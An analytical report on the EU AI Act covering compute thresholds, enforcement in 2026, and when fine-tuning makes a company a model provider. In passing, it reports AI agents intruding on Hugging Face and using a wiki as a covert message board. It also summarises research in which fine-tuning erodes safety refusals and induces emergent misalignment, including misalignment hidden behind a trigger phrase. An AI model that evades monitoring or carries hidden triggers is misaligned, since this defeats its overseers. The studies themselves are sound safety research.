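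The events of 2026 support the premise better for cyberattacks. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, describes a sharp rise in systemic risk as the latest models gained dangerous hacking abilities, and cites attacks by AI systems on European IT systems. This evidence is confounded, because the companies with the most capable models also run unusually risky tests on them and give them a lot of autonomy. Hazard also depends on who can access a model and which safeguards remain. Recital 111 would allow a threshold based partly on how a provider markets a model or how many people use it, but the 10^25 presumption takes neither into account.

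### A biology model outside the rules

Biology is the clearest counterexample to the premise that general ability is what matters. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters.

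Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that the model could make four steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They did not test whether anyone with access to ESM3 got further than someone without it. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

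Their legal argument is stronger. ESM3 generates proteins, not language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose AI model. It also resembles the chess and weather models that the Guidelines exclude, because its subject is narrow. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when designating a model as posing systemic risk, so the legislators apparently had biological risks in mind. But designation does not solve the problem, because the Commission can designate only a model that is already a general-purpose AI model.

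ESM3's training compute makes the gap wider than the paper suggests. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens. That version has 1.4 billion parameters, so by the usual formula one pass through the data takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and reaching the reported figure would take some 165 passes. The version with 98 billion parameters would need between two and three, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that version. The smallest version, which is the downloadable one, therefore probably used less than 10^23 FLOP and would fail both parts of the Commission's indicator.

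The law leaves some room for a different result. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as general, and ESM3 can do many tasks within biology. The indicator also allows exceptions. The Commission could decide that breadth within one science is enough, but it would then have to explain why a weather model with many uses is different.

### What compute has in its favour

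Supporters can accept most of these counter-examples and still defend the threshold. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can run benchmarks only once there is a model to test. The AI Office can therefore prepare early, and small companies can tell without expensive tests that they are far below the threshold. Hacker and colleagues accept a clear numerical line as a legitimate way to spare smaller firms and concentrate enforcement, but object that the Act presents this practical choice as a definition of systemic risk.

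Compute is easy for a provider to calculate but harder for others to check. An open letter described by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

Designation also answers some of the counter-examples. The Commission could designate a distilled language model with outstanding abilities as soon as it learned of those abilities. It cannot easily designate ESM3, or a model whose abilities nobody outside the company has measured. The threshold therefore seems defensible as a first filter for large language models, if the AI Office also tests models below it. The threshold is a poor guide to hazard in specialised fields such as protein design.

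### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and demand access to it. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a structured dialogue normally comes before such an order, and that the Commission can make commitments the provider offers there binding.

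Article 101 caps fines at 3% of turnover for large companies, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading or incomplete answers and for refusing access to a model. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request gets a second one before it risks a fine.

The office has also opened three complaint channels, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. One is for the public, one is for companies that build on a model and find its documentation or security inadequate, and one is for whistleblowers. These channels could alert the office to problems that providers do not report.

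The office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

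At first it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Cornelißen reported in mid-September that the requests had gone mainly to companies without an informal dialogue with the AI Office, and both companies had one. By mid-October both had received requests about the summer's incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk reports that the Commission's further questions in November also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

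The speed of incident reporting is now in dispute. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. If OpenAI waited weeks to report, and if Article 55 applied to the agents, the AI Office could test what "without undue delay" means.

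On 11 September Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The only known measures under the Act so far are requests for information and public warnings, not recalls or fines. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing, but it is unclear how many people it has for this work.

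## When changing a model makes you its provider

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 fall on a model's provider, but companies often change a model after its provider has released it. A bank, for example, might train one further on its own letters. Under Recital 97 of the Act, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one. The recital sets no minimum size for the change, and Mayer Brown's summary of the July 2026 amendments mentions no new rule on this.

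The Commission's Guidelines fill this gap by borrowing from the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type. By the same reasoning, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if and only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

As the European Commission reads the AI Act, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the change to the model is significant. Since companies cannot easily measure significance, the Commission uses as an indicator whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

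It is unclear how firm the one-third rule is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, describes it as an "indicative criterion". If so, a company that used half the original compute but barely changed the model could argue that it is not a provider, and the AI Office could argue that a change using much less compute was significant. But the European Commission, in its answers to common questions, treats the rule as nearly fixed. It says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company well below a third can probably expect the AI Office to leave it alone.

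A modifier could also argue that the Act never makes it a model provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that Article 25, which turns some companies into providers of systems that others built, covers only high-risk systems. Recital 109 limits a provider's duties after fine-tuning to the fine-tuning itself, but it may refer only to original providers. Hacker and Holweg do not rule out this argument, but they consider it much more likely that some modifiers are providers, because otherwise the Act would leave a gap. If a company fine-tuned a systemic-risk model on hate speech and launched a chatbot, for example, the company would not owe the Article 55 duties, the original provider would not have made the change, and the high-risk rules do not cover ordinary chatbots.

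### The rule in numbers

The rule is relative because the same fine-tuning data costs more compute on a bigger model. By the usual formula, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and updating all the parameters on d further tokens takes about 6 × N × d. The share is therefore

(6 × N × d) / (6 × N × D) = d / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so for an ordinary full fine-tune the modifier only has to compare token counts.

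Alder trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If Birch fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of CVs and job adverts, it uses less than a millionth of the original training compute. Birch would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass a third. The Guidelines' sample calculations assume that a modern training chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. On those assumptions, Birch's fine-tune takes about two and a half chip-hours, and reaching a third of the original compute takes 1.2 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tune would cost $5 and reaching a third would cost $2.4 million.

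The harder cases involve larger modifications. The Guidelines do not work through any of the following, so the results are inferences from their wording.

| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share of the original | Result under the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 31% | Not a provider, though the total is 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 38% | Provider, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk |
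| 5 × 10^25, figure known | 5 × 10^24 | 10% | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^25, figure unknown | 5 × 10^24 | Cannot be calculated | Provider of a systemic-risk model, because a substitute threshold applies |

The first row shows a gap in the rules, which may leave nobody with the systemic-risk duties. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Guidelines count the compute used to produce those weights towards the new model's total. The modified model therefore exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. But its modifier is not a provider under the one-third rule, and the original developer's model, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold.

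According to Hacker and Holweg, the April 2025 draft of the Guidelines also made a modifier the provider if the combined compute crossed 10^25 for the first time. They welcomed this test because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing up development. The final section on modifiers leaves the test out. The AI Office could still argue that crossing the Act's threshold is a significant change in systemic risk, whatever share of the compute the modifier added. This seems the better reading because the one-third rule, unlike the threshold, is not in the Act, but a modifier that had relied on the one-third rule would have a reasonable defence.

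Without the second trigger, several modifiers can also pass the threshold together. If three companies in turn each add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.4 × 10^25, but none of them has used more than a quarter of the compute behind the model it received. Averaging the weights of two compatible models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each takes almost no compute and produces a merged model with a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25.

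Estimates near the threshold are unreliable because the Commission accepts a 30% error in compute figures, and the modifier's share is calculated from two of them. A modifier that estimates its own compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the original model's at 8 × 10^24 FLOP calculates a share of 30%, but if each figure can be off by 30% in either direction, the true share could be anywhere between 16% and 56%.

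These rules do not apply to a company that changes its own model. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) would have treated a developer's own model as a new one after a sufficiently large modification, but Orrick notes that the final version applies the compute threshold only to downstream actors. Alder could therefore use as much compute to improve its model as it used to build it, and the law would still treat the result as the same model. A rival that modified Alder's model with that much compute would become the provider of a new one.

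### When the original compute is unknown

Modifiers often do not know the original training compute, and Annex XII does not require the provider to tell them. They can usually estimate it for an open-weight model, because the parameter count is visible and many developers publish the number of training tokens, but they may have neither figure for a closed model.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

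These substitutes can be much stricter than the rule they replace. In the last two rows of the table, two companies make the same change to the same model. The company that knows the original model's training compute owes nothing as a model provider, while the company that doesn't know it owes the full set of systemic-risk duties. The difference is greater for models below the systemic-risk tier. If Alder kept its training compute secret and Birch could not estimate it, Birch's threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. On the earlier price assumption, an 80-billion-token modification costs about $37,000, which many small firms could afford.

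Because the substitutes are strict, modifiers have a reason to look for an estimate and customers have a reason to ask for the number. Alder could put most of its customers far below the threshold by disclosing that number. Orrick expects original providers to reconsider what their licences require of modifiers, such as disclosing information about performance.

A modifier may also not know which substitute applies. The two differ by a factor of 100, and the choice depends on whether the original model is in the systemic-risk tier. A modifier that cannot estimate the original model's compute will have trouble determining its tier unless the provider discloses it or the Commission lists the model.

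### Fine-tuning through an API

Many developers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to the customised model through the API. The customer chooses the data and the purpose but never receives the weights.

According to a footnote in the Guidelines, whether the original provider or the customer has modified the model in this arrangement depends on the case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If Birch used such a service from Alder, Alder would probably count as the modifier. The customised model would then remain part of the lifecycle of Alder's original model, and Alder's duties would still cover it, however much compute Birch had paid for.

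That result makes practical sense, because Alder can screen the training data, test the customised model before Birch uses it and switch it off later, while Birch can only check its own data. The argument reverses if Birch downloads the weights and trains them on servers rented from a cloud company, because Birch then decides what happens to the weights. Intermediate arrangements are harder to classify, such as one where a cloud company runs the training on Birch's instructions and Birch can use the weights but not copy them. The footnote does not rank control of the weights against control of the data.

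Hacker and Holweg would also treat a company as a general-purpose model's provider if it puts its own name on the model without changing it. They draw an analogy with Article 25, under which a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes that system's provider. On their view, a company called Birch that offered its staff "Birch-GPT" would have a model provider's duties, but it would not if it chose a made-up name that did not suggest any part in the model's development. The Guidelines do not adopt this analogy, which is weak because Article 3 requires a model provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and a company that only renames a model has done neither.

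### What the new provider owes

Recital 109 limits the duties of a modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. Its technical documentation need only cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary need only cover the data it used. If Birch trained Alder's model on another 6 trillion tokens, Birch would describe those tokens and its own training run, and Alder would still have to describe the first 15 trillion. A modifier from outside the EU also needs an authorised representative.

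The rules are much more demanding for someone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become a provider. The Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier has to notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties, which the Guidelines do not limit to the modification. Such a limit would be hard to apply, because a company cannot test the dangers of a fine-tune apart from the model that contains it.

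A modifier could try to rebut the presumption. Some modifications make a model weaker or narrower, such as training it to forget information about weapons of mass destruction. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), gives this example and notes that a change can also leave a model so specialised that it is no longer general-purpose. In that case the model chapter of the Act would not apply to the new model.

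### Why a third?

Paragraph 65 of the Guidelines gives the Commission's reasons. They amount to three premises about modifications above the threshold:

1. The model's properties change enough to matter to authorities and to companies that build on it, so the modifier should document the change.
2. The modification has used a lot of data, so the modifier should have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.
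3. If the original poses systemic risk, the modified model poses a significantly different risk, which the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen in its own assessment.

These premises justify imposing duties above the one-third threshold. To justify sparing everyone below it, the Commission also needs the premise that smaller modifications change little, use little data, or have effects that the original provider can foresee and deal with. The Guidelines imply this but do not argue for it. Foreseeability matters most, because below the threshold Article 55 requires a risk assessment only from the original provider.

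The premise about data holds for ordinary fine-tuning, where compute and tokens rise together. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. Most of the compute goes into the attempts, and the outside data may be only a set of problems with answers, so a modifier could pass the one-third compute threshold with little third-party data. Conversely, a company could fine-tune a model on 10 million tokens of pirated novels, or roughly 75 books, without having to publish a training summary, although ordinary copyright law would still apply.

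### Small changes to behaviour

Some of the evidence against foreseeability comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chatbots, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on harmless collections of instructions and answers. Meta and OpenAI had trained these models to refuse harmful requests. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how many received the worst score.

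After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset of about 50,000 examples, the share of answers with the worst safety score rose from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2, and from about 5% to about 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Alpaca contains several million, so the fine-tuning used a few millionths of the original compute. A company could cause this damage by accident while trying to make a more helpful assistant. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but did not fully undo it.

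These are old models, and the results do not show how much current ones would lose. The test also measured whether the models answered, not whether their answers would help anyone cause serious harm. Still, the finding suggests that a change made with little compute can have a large effect. People who set out to remove a model's safeguards can usually do so with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

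In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, including dangerous advice and praise for AI enslaving humans, about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to show this effect. The original GPT-4o gave none.

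In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions, not just about code. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. Its answers to other questions were then misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could have missed the problem.

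In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and training a single very small add-on to a model's weights was enough to produce it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect, but a company that modifies a model has to test it to know that it needs this remedy.

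These experiments count against the Commission's premise because they show that compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that an original provider can foresee the change. Since 2023, any serious developer has been able to foresee that fine-tuning may weaken refusals. It can fine-tune its own model on harmless data before release, measure how much its refusals weaken and plan for that. But it cannot predict the effect of a dataset it has never seen. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

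Release mode matters here, although the one-third rule does not depend on it. The GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o experiments ran through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Under the Guidelines' view of control, OpenAI would probably have been the modifier, with both the duty and the means to check the result. The Llama experiment used downloaded weights, so Meta had no opportunity to inspect that particular model, though it could foresee the general problem.

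### Small changes to capabilities

Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that it is easier to damage a model's safeguards than to add capabilities. This gives the Commission's approach some support, because a modification that uses little compute may make a model more willing to cause harm without making it more able to. But training that uses little compute can also greatly increase a model's abilities.

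DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.79 million used for V3 on the same kind of chip. An experimental version, R1-Zero, took about 3.6% and raised the score on a demanding school mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%. Chip-hours are not the same as FLOP. Before DeepSeek gave these numbers, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about a fifth of the compute for V3's main training run, but both estimates are below a third.

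DeepSeek was changing its own model, so the rule would not have applied to it. If another company had downloaded V3's weights and done the same work, it would not have become a provider under the one-third rule, but it very likely would have under the legal test behind that rule, since a more than fourfold rise in a mathematics score looks like a significant change in capabilities. The AI Office would have to decide whether to follow the legal test or the one-third indicator.

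The share of compute that legally counts might be even smaller than 5%. Below the systemic-risk tier, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate the model's attempts, and it is not clear that this compute is included.

Some gains take far less compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a stronger Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, about four millionths of the original compute by the Guidelines' formulas. On a competition exam with 30 problems, which is a small test, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15, and to 17 when it was also made to reason for longer. The original model probably already had much of this ability, and the training made it usable. Whether training adds an ability or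 makes an existing one usable may not matter much to a regulator, because a user can do more with the modified model either way.

An earlier review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), suggests that such gains are not unusual. Most of the enhancements it covered improved a model's results on the relevant tests as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning, where used, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review also covered prompting and access to tools, which change the system but not the model.

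Post-training, which is everything after the main training run, is using more compute, and this supports the Commission's case. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that it may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. That is two-thirds as much as the earlier training, so an outside company that did the same to someone else's model would easily exceed the rule's threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet its criterion today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But more efficient methods weaken the case, because a modifier can achieve the same gain with less compute relative to the original training.

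### Testing for risk instead

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule and adding a second test, a combination they call "compute and consequence scanning". A modifier above the one-third compute threshold would be a provider unless extensive evidence shows otherwise. A modifier below it would have to assess what could go wrong using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. If this reveals a major new risk, the modifier would be a provider despite the low compute.

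In their examples, a company that fine-tunes a model on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but one that uses news reports containing personal data might not, because the model could learn to accuse real people of crimes. A change in any risk relevant to the Act would trigger the ordinary model duties, but only a change in systemic risk would trigger the duties in Article 55.

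This follows the Commission's own legal test more closely than compute alone does, and it would cover the hate-speech chatbot. But it has three weaknesses. Every company would have to assess risks just to find out whether it is required to. Two careful companies could also reach different answers, and neither could be sure that the AI Office would agree.

The third weakness comes from Hacker and Holweg's evidence against the compute rule. They cite emergent misalignment to show that small fine-tunes can be dangerous, but an advance scan relies on someone recognising the danger in the data. It would probably flag insecure code or bad medical advice but miss Alpaca, which looks harmless and still weakened refusals. The modifier has to test the finished model to catch such cases, and Hacker and Holweg themselves describe testing every fine-tune as a considerable burden for companies without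 the expertise.

Hacker and Holweg would also apply the scan to changes that leave the weights untouched, such as new standing instructions or a search tool that feeds documents to the model. These changes usually would not make anyone a model provider, but a tool that retrieved files from a nuclear oversight agency might. This fits poorly with the Act's distinction between models and systems. They partly concede the point in another example, where a maintenance assistant endangers workers by citing outdated manuals. The fault there is in the system, and they would leave it to liability law and the high-risk rules.

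### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the two models. In their preferred version, an evaluator measures each model's level in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

If the original scores 4, 4, 3 and 3 on some scale and the modified model scores 4, 4, 3 and 5, the distance is 2. Policymakers would choose the limit above which a modified model counts as new. This measure has the advantage of adding up successive changes in the same direction, so a regulator could compare the final model with the first even if several companies had each made a modest change.

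The measure would detect R1-Zero more readily than the one-third rule does. But it would miss most of what Qi and Betley found, because a model's behaviour can become less restrained while its abilities stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a profile of a model's tendencies, which they leave for later work. They also describe a method that compares two models' answers question by question. It detects narrower changes, but its result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses.

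They are open to using compute as a shortcut, but object that nobody has established how well it predicts changes in behaviour, and that the relationship differs between methods. Training small add-on matrices takes less compute than updating every weight, and storing the weights at lower precision can change a model's behaviour with hardly any compute. They propose an experiment that applies one common method at many strengths to several models and measures the change in behaviour each time. They would set a compute limit only if compute predicted that change. The Commission has set its limit without publishing such a study.

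### Who is best placed to act?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whom to regulate when models are modified. It notes that modifiers can add capabilities or damage safeguards, and so defeat rules that bind only the original developer. But modifiers are numerous, varied and increasing quickly, so regulating them directly would be hard to enforce and could harm innovation. The paper's authors expect that regulators will need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They think direct duties for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. In other cases, they consider softer tools, such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules.

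This approach works well for hosted fine-tuning but poorly for open weights. Alder can refuse a suspicious dataset on its own servers, but once Birch has downloaded the weights, Alder can only rely on its licence. The case for direct duties is therefore strongest for those who modify powerful open models, who are also the hardest modifiers for a regulator to find.

Liability law already covers part of the gap. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as a manufacturer. The company can then be liable for death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data. Hacker and Holweg want courts to treat the new provider under the AI Act and the new manufacturer under the directive as the same company. If courts also adopted the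 one-third rule, nearly every fine-tuner would fall outside both roles. Courts don't have to adopt it, because the Guidelines expressly do not apply to liability.

### The case for a lenient rule

The Commission defends its approach mainly on the ground that it gives companies certainty. A company can compare two token counts in an afternoon, before it spends anything on training. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's overview page, calls the approach "pragmatic" because minor changes do not bring provider duties. Under a risk-based test, the hospital group in the discharge-notes example would need to run statistical tests on its modified model, and perhaps consult a lawyer, before it knew whether the model chapter applied.

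The number of companies strengthens this argument. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might have been. The AI Office can realistically supervise a few hundred models. But probably many thousands of companies, most of them small, adapt these models. A Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses do not develop their own. If every fine-tune made a company a provider, the office would receive a great deal of paperwork about harmless changes.

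A lower threshold would also do little for safety below the systemic-risk tier, because the duties there do not require safeguards. If Birch became a provider, it would have to describe its training data, but not restore any refusals that its fine-tuning had weakened. The studies of damaged safeguards are therefore a weak argument for lowering the threshold for these models.

They are a stronger argument in the systemic-risk tier, where a modifier has no duties under the model chapter if it uses less than a third of the original compute, and all of them if it uses more. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded systemic-risk model with a millionth of the original compute does not have to check whether the model still refuses to help with a cyberattack. Requiring the full Article 55 programme would be out of proportion to a $5 training run. A short standard test of refusals before release would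 fit the evidence better, but the Act has no such intermediate duty, and the Commission cannot create one through guidelines.

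## Duties of those who build on a model and those who use it

Most companies that work with general-purpose AI build products on another company's model or use such products, without training a model or changing one enough to become its provider. These activities bring no duties under Chapter V of the Act, which contains the rules for models. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explained in its note on the draft Guidelines that companies integrating a model without modifying it have only the duties for AI systems. The final Guidelines did not change this.

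Those duties depend mostly on what the system is for. In December 2026, system providers and deployers have to support AI literacy, avoid the banned practices and be open about their use of AI. The much heavier duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027.

### Duties that already apply

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The supermarket chain Dogwood could probably comply by giving its recruiters a short course on what the hiring tool's scores mean and when to distrust them.

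Article 5 bans certain practices for both providers and deployers. The newest ban, on sexual images of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, has a different test for each role. A provider breaks it by supplying a system that is intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to generate such material. If an advertising agency uses an unsafe image generator to make pictures of sofas, the generator's provider breaks the ban but the agency does not.

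A teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home seems to fall outside the ban, because private users are not deployers. National criminal law may apply, but the AI Act relies on the provider's safeguards. The measures expected of the provider depend partly on how it released the system. According to the recitals, a provider that keeps control through a platform or web interface could trace and report misuse, and corrective measures need only be reasonable for the mode of release, for example open source. The Act does not define a "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether installing someone else's free add-on would count as one.

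Article 50's transparency rules require providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*. The European Commission lists chatbots, AI agents and avatars as examples of such systems. Providers of generative systems must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control.

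Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market then had until 2 December to add the marks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for most companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### What makes a use high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

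Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification simply by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, as the law firm Freshfields notes. If Alder's terms forbid recruitment but its website recommends the chatbot to personnel departments, the chatbot may still be high-risk. The consultation on the draft closed in July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

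Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so Cedar's hiring tool remains high-risk.

Under Article 16, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document and log how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also make the system accurate, robust and secure, and check all this in a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. For most Annex III systems, including Cedar's, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

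Deployers have lighter duties than providers, but these cover matters a provider cannot control from a distance. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority.

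Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, these include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain financial purposes, such as credit scoring. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists healthcare, education and housing among the services covered. Dogwood would not need an assessment before using Cedar's tool, but a city council would, and a private hospital that used it to hire nurses probably would too.

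### One model in three uses

Suppose Alder's model, unmodified, is part of three products. One drafts marketing text for Dogwood. Another is Cedar's hiring tool, now built directly on Alder's model. The third, which a software company sells to hospitals, suggests treatments for individual patients. Alder has the same model duties in all three cases, but the duties of the companies that build and use the products differ from case to case.

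| Use | The system's provider | The deployer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing text | Marks the generated text and, unless it is obvious, tells people that they are dealing with AI | Discloses deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 (marking by 2 December 2026 for older systems) |
| Screening job applicants | Meets the high-risk requirements and assesses its own compliance | Oversees the tool, keeps logs, and informs workers and applicants; some deployers also assess the effect on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
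| Advising patients | Meets the high-risk requirements as part of the medical device assessment | Oversees the application, monitors it and keeps logs | 2 August 2028 |

The AI literacy duty and the ban on certain practices apply in addition to the duties listed in every row. The transparency duties can also apply, for example if Cedar's tool interviews applicants by chat.

Dogwood has almost no duties in the marketing case. A leaflet about cheese is not normally a matter of public interest, so Dogwood would not normally have to disclose that AI wrote it. Dogwood also need not disclose that AI drafted a press release on food safety if an employee edits the release and takes responsibility for it.

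Dogwood must tell applicants that it is using the tool to screen them. It would also have to inform existing staff and their representatives before using the tool on staff, for example to choose whom to promote.

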